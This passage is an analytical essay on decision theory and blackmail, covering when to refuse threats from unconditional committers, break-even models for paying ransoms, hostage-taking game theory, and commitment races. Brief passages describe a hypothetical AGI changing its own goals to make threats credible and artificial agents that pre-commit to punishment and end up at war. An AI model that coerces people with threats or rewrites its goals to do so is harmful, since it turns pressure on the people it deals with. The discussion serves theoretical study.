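The stone comes out the same way in every column because it would do the same thing in any circumstances. One can argue that an unconditional committer resembles it:

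1. A demand is a threat only if refusing it leaves the target worse off than it would have been had extortion been impossible.
2. An unconditional committer makes the same demand, and does the same harm to anyone who refuses, whether or not targets ever pay.
3. Had extortion been impossible, the target would therefore have suffered the harm anyway.
4. So refusing leaves the target no worse off than the baseline, and the demand is not a threat.
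5. Paying leaves the target better off than the baseline by *h* − *c*, provided that payment prevents the harm. The demand is in effect an offer.

If a river will do $1,000,000 of damage to a house unless the owner spends $1,000 on a flood barrier, nobody would advise her to refuse on principle. If a fault started the blackmailer's program, the target faces the same choice between paying $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. By this argument, it should treat the program as a hazard it can pay to avoid, and a policy of refusing threats would not apply.

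The argument is valid, but premise 2 goes beyond the definition of an unconditional committer. By definition, such an adversary makes its demand whatever *this target's* policy is. Premise 2 adds that it would do so even if no target anywhere ever gave in.

Some adversaries meet the stronger condition. A commenter on Nesov's post describes a crazy person who enjoys blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave yours alone. He would blow it up whether or not anyone had ever paid him, so his demand counts as an offer under the no-threat baseline. The commenter still calls it blackmail, and most people probably would. The lender who repossesses a house also has a reason to act that doesn't depend on scaring anyone.

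A blind committer usually doesn't meet this condition. It ignored this target's policy, but it bound itself because targets often pay, and would have had no reason to do so if extortion had been impossible. The same is true of the man who writes to every dentist in the country. It's doubtful that even the faulty program meets the condition. The fault had nothing to do with anyone's policy, but nobody would have written a blackmail program if blackmail couldn't work.

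Whether these adversaries make threats therefore depends on how many targets we imagine refusing. If only this target becomes known for refusing, none of the adversaries acts differently, so, like the river, they make no threats. If every target refuses, the blind committer, the dentists' blackmailer and the author of the program all stay away, so their demands are threats.

Elhauge can imagine every target refusing because a court's decision not to enforce covers everyone. A single target controls only its own policy, and perhaps indirectly the policies of others who reason as it does, so what it gains by refusing depends only on changes to those policies. A dentist who applies Elhauge's test learns that she has received a contrived threat, but she may wrongly conclude that refusing will protect her.

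The comparison with flood protection has a further weakness. Buying a flood barrier doesn't cause more floods, but an adversary can use a payment to fund its next demand, and other adversaries may hear about it. Even if the original demand is not a threat, paying may encourage demands that are.

### Why moral baselines give a different answer

The argument above fails on Wertheimer's account, because he rejects premise 1. A man who enjoys blowing up cars has no right to blow up yours. If he does so when you refuse to pay, he leaves you worse off than you ought to be, and it makes no difference that he would have done it anyway. Nozick's slave owner is such a case. The owner was going to beat the slave whatever the slave did, and Nozick still concluded that the owner was threatening him.

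White's explanation of what is wrong with such threats leads to the same conclusion. In White's view, a coercer makes the victim responsible for ensuring that the coercer behaves as he should have behaved anyway. The car bomber does this whether or not his mind is already made up. A malfunctioning program doesn't, because it has no duties, although its owner may have been negligent.

These judgments seem right. The slave has a complaint against his owner that the householder doesn't have against the river, and no decent court would hold him to a promise he made to escape a beating. But it may still be best for him to do the task, because if he refuses, the owner will beat him whatever policy the slave had adopted. A moral baseline identifies who has wronged whom, but a refusal policy is worthwhile only if it prevents demands, and some wrongful demands can't be prevented.

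Elhauge makes much the same objection to Nozick. He argues that the moral baseline changes the verdict only when the adversary would have done the wrongful thing anyway, and in those cases blocking the deal ensures that the wrong occurs. If the law punishes the wrong too lightly, he would rather increase the punishment. But his argument assumes that the adversary would have gone ahead, and the target often has only the adversary's word for that.

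### The trouble with asking what would have happened

No one can observe what would have happened if extortion were impossible, and adversaries have good reasons to misdescribe it. Armstrong gives familiar examples from diplomacy. One negotiator regrets that he may not be able to control his army when it arrives, and another explains that his president is crazy and needs some sort of concession. Without openly threatening anything, both are trying to convince the other side that the harm will come by default, which would make their statements warnings rather than threats.

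Elhauge counts anger as contrived, even when it is real, if people work themselves into it to make their threats believable. An adversary could even acquire a real desire to do the harm, much as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an artificial agent changing its own goals to make its threats credible. To classify such an adversary, the target has to know both its current motives and why it came to have them.

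The counterfactual is also hard to define. One reply to the proposal in Nesov's comments was that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" isn't a well-defined agent. It might refuse every demand or hand out $1,000 at random, and an adversary would treat those two policies differently. Stipulating that the target always refuses removes the vagueness, but then the baseline already includes the policy it was supposed to help choose.

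Nesov's worry is more basic. By the time a target decides how to respond, the adversary has made its demand, so the default in which it made none is no longer possible. He asked why this impossible situation deserves more attention than one in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster gives somebody $1,000. A commenter answered that a convincing policy of refusal could have brought about the default, but not the monster's gift. That answer seems right if the adversary is responsive. But no policy of the target's could have stopped an unconditional committer from making its demand, so the answer gives no reason to measure that demand against the default.

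Later in the thread, Nesov offered a definition along these lines as his "current guess": you are being blackmailed when you wish the situation weren't happening and your best response is whatever makes it as unlikely as possible. Under this definition, refusing blackmail is always correct, but the rule no longer gives any guidance, because the target must first find out whether refusing makes such demands less likely. Once it knows that, classifying the demand as blackmail adds little.

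### Drawing the line before the letter arrives

If threats are defined against a moral baseline, "refuse all threats" covers the car bomber, and a target that follows the rule loses the car without deterring anybody. If the baseline instead depends on the effect of the target's own refusal, the rule doesn't cover him, so the target pays. When an unconditional committer demands $1,000 and backs the demand with $1,000,000 of harm, the second definition saves the target $999,000. A target facing a responsive adversary has the opposite interest, because it wants that adversary to expect a refusal.

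A target has to give identical letters the same response, so it can't wait to learn which kind of adversary has written before settling what counts as a threat. If it adopts the rule "pay only those who would have done it anyway", it still has to decide what a letter must contain, or what else it must know about the author, before it pays.

Responsive adversaries will take that decision into account. If targets pay people who seem to love blowing up cars, more people will make themselves look that way. A letter's author decides whether to write and how to appear before the target works out who sent it. The target therefore has to set the exceptions before the letter arrives, when the target knows at most how common each kind of adversary is.

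Armstrong thinks that picking some default matters more than picking exactly the right one, since people adjust once they know what it is. That is a reason to prefer a default that outsiders can check, and contract law has moved in this direction. Elhauge would in principle enforce a deal with someone who would have taken the threatened action anyway out of anger. But courts generally require an objective reason for the action, because anger is easy to fake and hard to measure. Elhauge accepts that they will sometimes refuse to enforce a deal with someone who really would have acted anyway. A target that applies the same test will occasionally lose its car because it refused someone who really does enjoy blowing up cars.

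## How the mix of adversaries decides whether paying is prudent

A target that cannot tell its adversaries apart can still compare a policy of paying with a policy of refusing if it has some idea how common each kind of adversary is. The following model is simple and is not a published result.

Among the adversaries who would threaten a target known to pay, a share *s* are unconditional committers, who would make the same demand of a target known to refuse. The rest are responsive and leave known refusers alone. Each demand is for a payment *c*, and refusing it brings a larger harm *h*. We assume for now that responsive adversaries never misjudge a target and that payment always prevents the harm.

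A known payer receives a demand from everybody and loses *c* each time. A known refuser receives demands only from the committers and loses *h* each time, which comes to *s* × *h* per potential adversary. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

*s* < *c*/*h*.

The ratio on the right is the break-even share. If the price is $1 million and the harm is $5 million, that share is 20%. With 100 potential adversaries, a payer loses $100 million, while a refuser loses $50 million if ten of them are committers and $150 million if thirty are.

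The same ratio set the limit on prediction errors in Mechanical Blackmail, because a refuser suffers the same harm whether the adversary ignored the refuser's policy or misread it.

The share *s* is the proportion of committers among the people who would threaten a payer. In this model, everyone who threatens a refuser is a committer, even if only one potential adversary in a thousand is. A refuser who judged its policy by the demands it received would wrongly conclude that refusing never deters anyone.

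### Mistaken threats and broken promises

Adversaries do misjudge targets, and payment sometimes fails. As before, *e* is the chance that a responsive adversary threatens a refuser by mistake. The refuser then hears from all the committers and from a fraction *e* of everyone else, so it loses [*s* + *e*(1 − *s*)] × *h* per potential adversary. Let *q* be the chance that the harm comes even after payment. The payer then loses *c* + *q* × *h*. Refusing is cheaper when

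*s* + *e*(1 − *s*) < *c*/*h* + *q*,

which puts the break-even share at (*c*/*h* + *q* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If the price is still $1 million and the harm $5 million, but one payment in ten fails and responsive adversaries misjudge one refuser in twenty, the payer loses $1.5 million per potential adversary. The break-even share of committers is 0.25/0.95, or about 26%. At that share, the refuser also loses $1.5 million, about $1.32 million of it to committers and the rest to mistaken adversaries.

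The table gives the break-even share for this and three other ratios of price to harm.

| Price as a share of the harm | No mistakes, payment always works | 5% of refusers misjudged | 10% of payments fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 47% | 60% | 58% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | Refusing always costs more | 10.1% | 5.4% |

Using one value of *q* for every adversary probably understates the case for refusing, because committers who want to do the harm are also the most likely to do it after taking the money. Jan Schnellenbach's *Appeasing nihilists?* describes the extreme case, a "lexicographic nihilist" who ranks damage to his enemy above everything else. No concession changes what he does, and the only way to stop him is to lock him up.

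Hostage-takers like this appear in a game from *Modeling Hostage-Taking* (Nax 2008), extended in *Calculating Terror* (Laster 2013). A "kidnapper" takes hostages only if he expects the government to pay, and releases them when it does. A "killer" takes hostages whatever he expects, and kills them even if the government pays. Against a killer, a government loses *c* + *h* if it pays and only *h* if it refuses. So if all the committers are killers, the government loses less by refusing, however many there are.

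If committers who are paid still do the harm with probability *b*, while responsive adversaries always keep their word and never misjudge anyone, the break-even share of committers becomes (*c*/*h*)/(1 − *b*). With a $1 million price and a $5 million harm, that share rises from 20% to 40% if half the paid committers do the harm anyway. If at least four-fifths of them do, refusing is at least as good as paying for any mix of adversaries.

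Laster also derives a threshold for the share of killers, but it works in the opposite direction. A government that is willing to pay in principle, and that finds both types taking hostages, pays only if the share of killers is below 1 − *c*/*h* with the losses used here, or 80% in the running example. A larger share of killers is a reason to refuse, because paying them achieves nothing, while having more committers who keep their promises is a reason to pay. A government that considered only how fanatical its adversaries were would miss this difference.

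The same game can settle into either of two patterns. In one, everyone takes hostages and governments of the willing type pay. In the other, no government pays and only killers take hostages. The second pattern saves the government *c* per potential hostage-taker, and it doesn't require much resolve, because a government that expects every hostage-taker to be a killer has nothing to gain by paying.

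### Cheap demands backed by great harm

In Mechanical Blackmail, the harm is a thousand times the price, so refusing is no better than paying once 0.1% of blackmailers are blind, even if the other 999 in every thousand predict perfectly.

Prediction errors lower the share of blind blackmailers at which refusing still saves money even further. At the 0.09% error rate that Yudkowsky and Soares consider, refusing saves only $100 on average, and one blind blackmailer in ten thousand is enough to cancel nearly all of that saving.

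Even a small share of committers can make refusal imprudent when the harm *h* is much larger than the price *c*. By refusing, the target saves *c* for each responsive adversary it deters, but loses *h* − *c* more to each committer than it would by paying. One committer therefore cancels the savings from *h*/*c* − 1 deterred adversaries, which is four when the harm is five times the price and 999 in Mechanical Blackmail.

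Doubts about the mix matter for the same reason. Both policies' losses change in proportion to *s*, so a target that is unsure of *s* should use its average estimate. Suppose it is 99% confident that there are no blind blackmailers, but allows a 1% chance that they make up a tenth of the total. Its average estimate is then 0.1%, the break-even share for Mechanical Blackmail. If paying cost $1 million and the harm were $5 million, the same doubt would hardly matter.

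If one payment in ten fails, the break-even share in Mechanical Blackmail rises from 0.1% to 10.1%, and nearly all of that comes from *q*. When the price is tiny compared with the harm, a target can mostly ignore the price, and refusing can be better only if payments fail more often than responsive adversaries misjudge refusers.

### Funding, haggling, bystanders and risk

The model treats each demand separately, but a payment can fund the next attack or show that attacking works. Suppose each payment brings the target *m* further demands on average, where *m* is less than one, and the target pays those too. Paying the first demand then costs *c*/(1 − *m*) on average. If every second payment brings another demand, the cost doubles and the break-even share in the running example rises from 20% to 40%.

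There is some evidence that this happens. Schnellenbach cites the 1975 kidnapping of the German politician Peter Lorenz, which ended in an exchange for prisoners and encouraged further attempts. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimate in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. Such figures don't measure *m* directly, because the later victims were often different people.

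The price may also depend on what the target is willing to pay. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) applies two standard bargaining games to criminals who know how much a victim values her files. If the victim can make counter-offers, the outcome depends partly on how patient each side is, and the criminals are usually happy to wait. If the criminals make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, the predicted ransom is just below the full value of the files.

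In that case *c*/*h* is close to one, and refusing is better for almost any mix of adversaries. A payer gets nearly nothing for its money, because it gives up about as much as the harm would have cost. (People in experiments often reject very unequal offers, so an adversary who wants to be paid may have to ask for less.)

A target might try to prevent this by setting a ceiling on what it will pay. Under the break-even rule, the ceiling is *s* × *h*, because paying beats refusing only below that price. If the harm is $5 million and 10% of adversaries are committers, the ceiling is $500,000. But adversaries who know the ceiling will demand just under it, and a target that pays will then do barely better than one that refuses.

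Counting harm to other people can raise or lower the break-even share. A kidnapped woman's family feels the loss if she dies, but other families suffer most of the harm from the kidnappings that its ransom encourages. A government has reason to count both. Counting the later victims adds to the harm done by paying, which raises the break-even share. If a government undervalued hostages because they were somebody else's relatives, counting them properly would raise *h* and lower the share. The family and the government could therefore agree about every fact, including the mix of kidnappers, and still disagree about whether to pay the ransom.

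Risk aversion generally favours paying, because paying replaces a small chance of a large loss with a certain but moderate one. Suppose a family has $6 million, faces one potential adversary, and values money logarithmically, so that losing half its wealth is equally bad whether it starts rich or poor. Paying leaves it with $5 million. Refusing leaves it with $6 million if the adversary is responsive and $1 million if not. Paying is the better choice when the share of unresponsive adversaries exceeds 1 − ln 5/ln 6, or about 10%, compared with 20% for a family that cares only about average losses.

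In the model in *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes*, a risk-averse family gains from insurance as long as it doesn't raise the risk of kidnapping too much. The family should insure fully if buying cover leaves that risk unchanged, and partially otherwise. An insured family can also ransom a hostage from a kidnapper who is more willing to kill. Insurance therefore makes paying less expensive for the family, which lowers the break-even share. But if kidnappers learn who has cover, some may target a family only because it is insured, and losses from those kidnappings count against paying.

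### Lapan and Sandler's conditions

Economists have asked a similar question about governments and hostages. In the best-known treatment, *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988), a government chooses how much to spend on protection and whether to commit in advance never to negotiate. As Sandler and Arce (2003) describe the game in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government's spending determines how likely a hostage-taking mission is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, and if they take hostages, the government decides whether to concede.

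In symbols, the terrorists attack when

(1 − θ)[*gW* + (1 − *g*)*N*] + θ*F* > 0.

Here θ is the chance that the mission fails, and *g* is the chance that the government concedes if the mission succeeds. The terrorists' payoffs are *W* for a concession, *N* for taking hostages without getting a concession, and *F* for a failed mission.

A pledge that everyone believes sets *g* to zero. If *N* and *F* are both negative, nobody attacks. If the publicity from holding hostages makes *N* positive while *F* is still negative, the government also has to raise θ above *N*/(*N* − *F*) to deter attacks. If the terrorists value even a failed mission, perhaps as martyrdom, they attack regardless.

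A group in the middle case is an unconditional committer with respect to payment, but it still responds to guards. If a target faces too many committers for refusal to be worthwhile, it may therefore be able to reduce their number by other means, such as guards.

Sandler and Arce list four conditions on which the effectiveness of the pledge depends:

- The terrorists believe it.
- Neither side is uncertain about the payoffs.
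- The terrorists gain only if the government concedes.
- The government spends enough on protection to prevent successful missions.

They doubt all four. A later chapter, *Terrorism* (Sandler and Arce, 2007), identifies at least five unstated assumptions behind a policy of never conceding and finds that they seldom hold.

The third condition amounts to *s* = 0, which is more than a refuser needs, because these are conditions for a pledge to end hostage-taking altogether. A pledge that leaves some hostage-taking in place can still lead to smaller losses than paying, as it does in the running example when committers are below 20%. So a no-concessions policy's failure to stop every kidnapping does not show that the government should have paid.

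The second condition causes more trouble, because a government doesn't know in advance whom the terrorists will seize. Suppose that one potential hostage in ten is an important official, whose harm would cost the government $32 million, and that harm to any of the others would cost it $2 million. The average is still $5 million. The ransom is $1 million for anyone, and a tenth of potential hostage-takers are committers who seize people at random. Refusing every time costs $0.5 million per potential hostage-taker, while paying every time costs $1 million.

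Once terrorists hold the official, however, the government can save $31 million by paying. Lapan and Sandler identify this as time inconsistency, where the policy that was best when the government adopted it is no longer best when the government must apply it. If the government makes an exception for officials, responsive hostage-takers will try to seize officials. If they all succeed, the average loss will rise to about $1.09 million, which is worse than paying every time.

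A government could prevent such exceptions by imposing a penalty on itself for making them, for instance through a constitutional amendment. Lapan and Sandler also consider a multi-period version in which conceding damages the government's reputation. The penalty and the reputational damage both make the pledge more believable, but they don't reduce the number of committers. A government that has bound itself can't change course if it discovers that committers are more common than it thought.

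Their own model of moderate and hardline terrorists led Sandler and Arce to a threshold that looks more like the break-even share. Moderates accept a small concession *M*, while hardliners reject it and turn to violence that costs the government *V*. Both accept a large concession *H*. The government gains *B* from an agreement with hardliners, before subtracting what it concedes. It can't tell the types apart, so it has to make everyone the same offer. The small one is better if the share of hardliners is at most

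(*H* − *M*)/(*V* + *B* − *M*).

With *H* = 10, *M* = 4, *V* = 5 and *B* = 8, this is two-thirds. As with the break-even share, the government weighs what it would overpay one group against the violence it would suffer from the other. But the moderates make demands whatever the government offers, so a firm policy saves money on them without deterring them. Sandler and Arce also worry that the small offer satisfies the moderates while the hardliners go on fighting.

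### When a causal agent is right to pay

Once a causal agent has received a demand, it compares *h* with *c* + *q* × *h*. The general condition reduces to this comparison if every adversary is a committer (*s* = 1) or if responsive adversaries threaten refusers as readily as payers (*e* = 1). The dentists' blackmailer, who looks only at how dentists behave on average, is an example of the second case. In effect, a causal agent always behaves as though its policy had no influence on who threatens it.

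Whether that is a weakness depends on how far the assumption is from the truth. In the simple case with 100 potential adversaries, a $1 million price and a $5 million harm, if ten of the adversaries are committers, a causal agent loses $100 million and a refuser loses $50 million. The causal agent's readiness to pay is then a vulnerability, and the agent should be willing to spend up to $50 million beforehand on a device that would make it refuse.

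If forty of the adversaries are committers, a refuser loses $200 million and the causal agent still loses $100 million. The other sixty threaten the causal agent only because it pays, so they are exploiting it. It is still right to pay, because it can't refuse those sixty without also refusing the forty, who would then do the harm.

A policy-choosing agent that had to treat all 100 adversaries alike would pay too, because it counts blind commitments the same way as prediction errors. If committers were rare, it would switch to refusing, while the causal agent would still pay.

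A causal agent may still refuse to pay if it expects further demands and knows that adversaries will watch what it does, because its act causally affects its reputation. In Laster's two-period game, a government that would rather pay a kidnapper may refuse in the first period to pass for one that never pays. Building a reputation doesn't help against an adversary that predicts the agent's choice from its reasoning before the agent has any record, or in a final encounter that nobody else will hear about.

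A target that pays when there are no committers wastes *c* per potential adversary, while one that refuses when there are only committers wastes *h* − *c*. These losses can differ greatly, as in Mechanical Blackmail, where they are $1,000 and $999,000. A target that knows so little that it considers every share of committers equally likely would expect half of its potential adversaries to be committers, so it should refuse only when the price is more than half the harm.

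## Whether to refuse a committer that could not have been deterred

Now suppose the target does know what it is dealing with. A letter demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of harm, as in Mechanical Blackmail, but the target has proof that a fault started the program. Nobody predicted anything, payment will stop the program, and nobody else will ever learn how the target responded. (Such proof is hard to come by, and how a target might get it is a matter for later.)

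A causal agent pays, as it would have paid the predicting blackmailer, but this time nobody has exploited its willingness to pay.

A functional agent seems to pay as well, because it treats the fault as fixed, like the smoking lesion.

The verdict is tentative because functional decision theory involves more than one agent's choice. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the agent has to suppose the theory itself recommends something different, which would affect everyone who has ever followed it. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable but has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so the theory recommends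 that he have children.

Schwarz also asks whether we can suppose that the theory answers one problem differently while keeping its answers to other problems fixed. He doesn't apply this question to faulty programs, but it matters a great deal there. If the agent can imagine paying the program while still refusing blackmailers who predict its response, paying saves it $999,000. If it can't, imagining that it pays the program means imagining that it pays every blackmailer, and it might refuse the program to deter people who have nothing to do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares have no worked-out rule for such suppositions. The natural reading is that an agent who can tell two problems apart can answer them differently, just as a calculator's answer to one sum doesn't determine its answer to another.

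An updateless agent chooses its response to every possible input before it knows who will write. It can choose to pay in some cases and refuse in others, and "a letter with proof of a fault" can be an input of its own. Suppose the agent originally gave such a letter a 1% chance of arriving. A policy of refusing it loses $10,000 on average, while a policy of paying loses $10. The agent can refuse every other letter under either policy, so paying this one doesn't weaken deterrence.

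The updateless agent refuses if its policy was too coarse, for instance because it settled on "never pay" without thinking about faults. It also refuses if a policy of paying such letters would have attracted enough of them. Here, paying would have to attract about ten more letters, on average, before refusing became the better policy. Those extra letters could come from people who make themselves resemble a fault, but not from genuine faults, which don't respond to the agent's policy.

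### Becoming blind on purpose

If targets refuse adversaries who predict them and pay those who don't, adversaries do better by not predicting. A blackmailer with a file on how the target has handled earlier threats could burn it unread and start the program anyway. Her commitment would then be real, made without regard to the target's policy.

Automation can do the same. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. Its main practical example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs outside its creator's control. In one game, the first player has a coin and can keep it or give it to the second, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Ordinarily the first player keeps the coin, because the second wouldn't destroy everything, himself included, over a coin.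 But if the second player can first deploy a program that triggers annihilation unless he gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

The program ignores the coin holder's policy, but its author had good reason to consider that policy. If the coin holder had already committed to keeping the coin whatever anybody deployed, deploying the program would have been suicidal. Committing first is generally an advantage in these games, and the first mover can even commit to punishing the other side for adopting a deterrent. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy whose submarines have orders to attack Britain if the prime minister leaves instructions to retaliate, so Britain's commitment would bring about the attack it was meant to prevent.

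They also found a weakness in a published escrow mechanism, which holds a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. The seller can deploy a program that forces the buyer to dispute a delivery that did arrive, and so lose a deposit. A second escrow mechanism doesn't have this weakness.

People can follow scripts too. In the discussion of *Blackmail, continued*, a forum post, one commenter compares an American prosecutor to a short program that threatens many charges, settles for a reasonable conviction if the defendant pleads guilty, and otherwise seeks the harshest punishment. The commenter concludes that a defendant gains nothing by signalling that he will never plead guilty. A reply argues that prosecutors follow the script because it works, perhaps because their bosses reward them for it, so the justice system is not "an unincentivisable rock".

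A third way to become unresponsive is to start wanting the harm for its own sake, like the agent Miller and colleagues imagine changing its own goals. Schwarz suggests a similar change for targets. A designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail could keep causal decision theory and give the agent enough pride that it would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than pay. But a blackmailer can become vindictive in the same way. If the two meet, they ruin each other, and each acts rationally given what it now wants. Pride is also no better than a refusal policy when a fault has started the program, because the proud agent loses the same $1,000,000 and there is no blackmailer to punish.

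Whether this threatens an exception for blind adversaries depends on how many more of them the exception would create. Take the earlier example of 100 potential adversaries, ten of them committers, with a price of $1 million and a harm of $5 million. A target that refuses everybody loses $50 million. Suppose instead that it pays only the blind, and can tell who is blind but not how they became so. If the other ninety don't change, it loses $10 million. Each one who blinds himself adds $1 million to that loss, so the exception saves money until forty have done it. If all ninety do, the target loses $100 million, the same as if it paid everyone.

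In general, the exception breaks even when *h*/*c* − 1 adversaries have blinded themselves for each original committer. The more severe the harm is relative to the concession, the more of these self-blinded adversaries a target can give in to before the exception leaves it worse off. But burning a file takes little effort, and someone who can automate one threat can probably automate a thousand.

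### Commitment races

Both sides can have an advantage in committing before they know much. Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past malice created their options. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation.

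When two such agents meet, the one that commits first gets most of what is at stake. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment and the other then learns of the commitment it has made. Which commitment came earlier in time matters little. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before finding out much about the other, or even before thinking hard about what the other might do. If Kokotajlo is right, ordinary strategic reasoning will produce unconditional committers.

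Targets can also race to commit, since they too have reason to adopt a refusal policy before learning what their adversaries have committed to. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two artificial agents each make a defensive commitment, long before they meet, to punish anyone who bullies them. They have picked slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a request that one thinks reasonable looks like bullying to the other, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo isn't certain that races like this will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

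*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents need not rush to commit. According to the post, an agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before looking at the other side's commitment. It can also commit to a graduated response, which limits the damage from a clash. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. They end up with 47% each.

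This works because the two sides can disagree by a small amount and punish each other by a small amount. In Mechanical Blackmail, the program either publishes or it doesn't, so a blackmailer committed to publishing and a target committed to refusing can't settle on an outcome in between.

### Judging a commitment by why somebody made it

One response to a deliberately blinded adversary is to focus on whoever decided to make it blind. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to be unfair. If a person turns himself into a rock with an ultimatum written on it, refusing the ultimatum punishes his decision to become a rock.

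The commenter doesn't expect hiding the rock's origin to help for long, because if most rocks that issue ultimatums used to be greedy people, targets will start to suspect every rock.

The legal scholars Finkelstein and Katz discuss a similar problem in criminal law, where defendants contrive to commit a crime under conditions that would normally justify or excuse it. For example, a man might drink himself senseless in order to kill someone while he isn't responsible for his actions. He has an excuse if the court considers only his state at the time of the killing, but he was sober when he made the plan. Elhauge's test for contrived threats also takes into account what happened earlier.

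The table shows what happens when the target knows how the adversary came to make the demand. It assumes, as before, that payment prevents the harm.

| Origin of the demand | Causal agent | Functional agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blackmailer wrongly predicted payment | Pays | Refuses, if such mistakes are rare enough | Refuses, if it expected such mistakes to be rare enough |
| A fault started the program | Pays | Seems to pay | Pays, if its policy singles out such letters |
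| The adversary blinded itself because it expected targets to pay the blind | Pays | Refuses, if that expectation depended closely enough on how agents like it decide | Refuses, if it expected paying to create enough such adversaries |
| The adversary committed without considering how targets treat committers | Pays | Seems to pay | Depends on what it believed beforehand |

The last case is hard to settle by looking at the reason for the commitment. The adversary decided to commit for money, so there is an earlier decision that a target could punish. But the adversary made that decision without considering how targets treat committers, so a policy of punishing such decisions could not have prevented it.

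The 2025 post's author noticed this after publishing and called it a potentially fatal flaw. A target could refuse self-made rocks except those who became rocks before realising that the target would give in to them. This exception doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to become a rock, because anyone who became one to take advantage of it wouldn't qualify. The target would save *h* − *c* whenever it met a qualifying rock, at no loss. But becoming a rock would then work for anyone who doesn't know that it works, and the race to commit in ignorance would start again.

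The exception is less safe than it looks, because a reward can spread a behaviour that nobody adopted for the reward. None of the photographers in Armstrong's third story planned to extort money from couples, but those who happened to work where lovers meet stayed in business. Similarly, if targets pay thoughtless committers, those committers will prosper, and other people will copy or hire them. The prosecutor's script could spread even if no prosecutor worked out why it succeeds. A target that makes the exception would therefore have to exclude from it any adversary who is around only because somebody paid their predecessors.

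The remaining cases are faults and the first generation of blind committers. A member of the first generation commits himself on a hunch that people generally pay. He deserves to lose, but if nobody is watching, refusing him is hard to justify by its consequences, because it deters nobody and costs the target an extra $999,000.

The post suggests that refusal might still matter because the target's reasoning, though perhaps far more complicated than the committer's, may consist partly of simple steps that the committer could imagine. This has some merit, since a person with a hunch that others will pay has probably asked himself what he would do in their place. He would then be a very bad predictor rather than a completely blind one, and the earlier limit on prediction errors would apply to him. If the harm is five times the price, refusing him is better only if his hunch leads him to spare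 more than four refusers in five. For Mechanical Blackmail, he would have to spare more than 999 in 1,000, and a hunch about people in general can't identify refusers that reliably.

A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* remembers Yudkowsky saying at a party that this sort of case was an open problem. Another commenter, who said that someone who turns into a rock is still an agent, didn't see the difficulty, and thought what matters is whether any agent benefits when the target gives in. The first-generation committer does benefit, but knowing that doesn't tell the target whether refusing could have deterred him.

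### Whether refusal is irrational once the threat is real

The case for paying a known committer can be set out as an argument:

1. The demand has arrived, and nothing the target does now can change that.
2. Paying costs less than refusing.
3. Nobody else's behaviour depends on the target's response.
4. A rational agent chooses the available act with the best outcome.
5. So a rational target pays.

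Schwarz would extend the conclusion to adversaries who do predict. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain never to be in such a situation again. The blackmailer predicts extremely reliably but not infallibly, so even a committed refuser might receive the demand. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, since you *are* being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

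A functional agent rejects the first premise if the blackmailer made a prediction. It treats its decision as determining what an accurate predictor would have foreseen, and therefore whether the demand arrives. This reply doesn't work when the letter comes from a faulty program, because the program sends it without predicting the agent's decision. If nothing else depends on its decision procedure, the functional agent then accepts every premise and agrees with Schwarz. His example therefore counts against functional decision theory only when a predictor has made a mistake, but it counts against refusing everyone on principle even when nobody made a prediction.

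The defender of a general refusal policy has to reject the fourth premise instead, and say that a rational agent chooses a policy and then sticks to it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this principle when they treat any commitment worth making as already made. Derek Parfit rejected a similar principle in 1984.

Parfit imagined two people on an island. One has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and he uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats and believes that doing so is rational. Then the bomber briefly forgets that the other man has changed, and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that acquiring the disposition to ignore threats was rational, but acting on it over the coconut was irrational.

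The bomber only had a lapse of memory, so he belongs with the predictors who make mistakes. Before the lapse, the slave had won his freedom through his new disposition. Refusing a program known to be faulty is harder to defend, because the refuser's disposition never protected him from faults.

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), takes a position between Parfit's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He judges acts by the plans they belong to, but thinks a plan is worth carrying through only if one can expect to do better that way than if one had never adopted it. Keeping a promise can pass this test, since the person who keeps it may already have gained more from being trusted than they lose by keeping it, but carrying out a threat that has failed to deter does not.

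A refusal policy is like a deterrent threat in that the target bears its cost only when it fails. A target without the policy would have received the same letter from the faulty program and paid $1,000. Carrying out the policy costs $1,000,000, so by Gauthier's test the target should give it up. Finkelstein and Katz raise the corresponding legal question of whether it is permissible to carry out a deterrent threat if it was permissible to make it.

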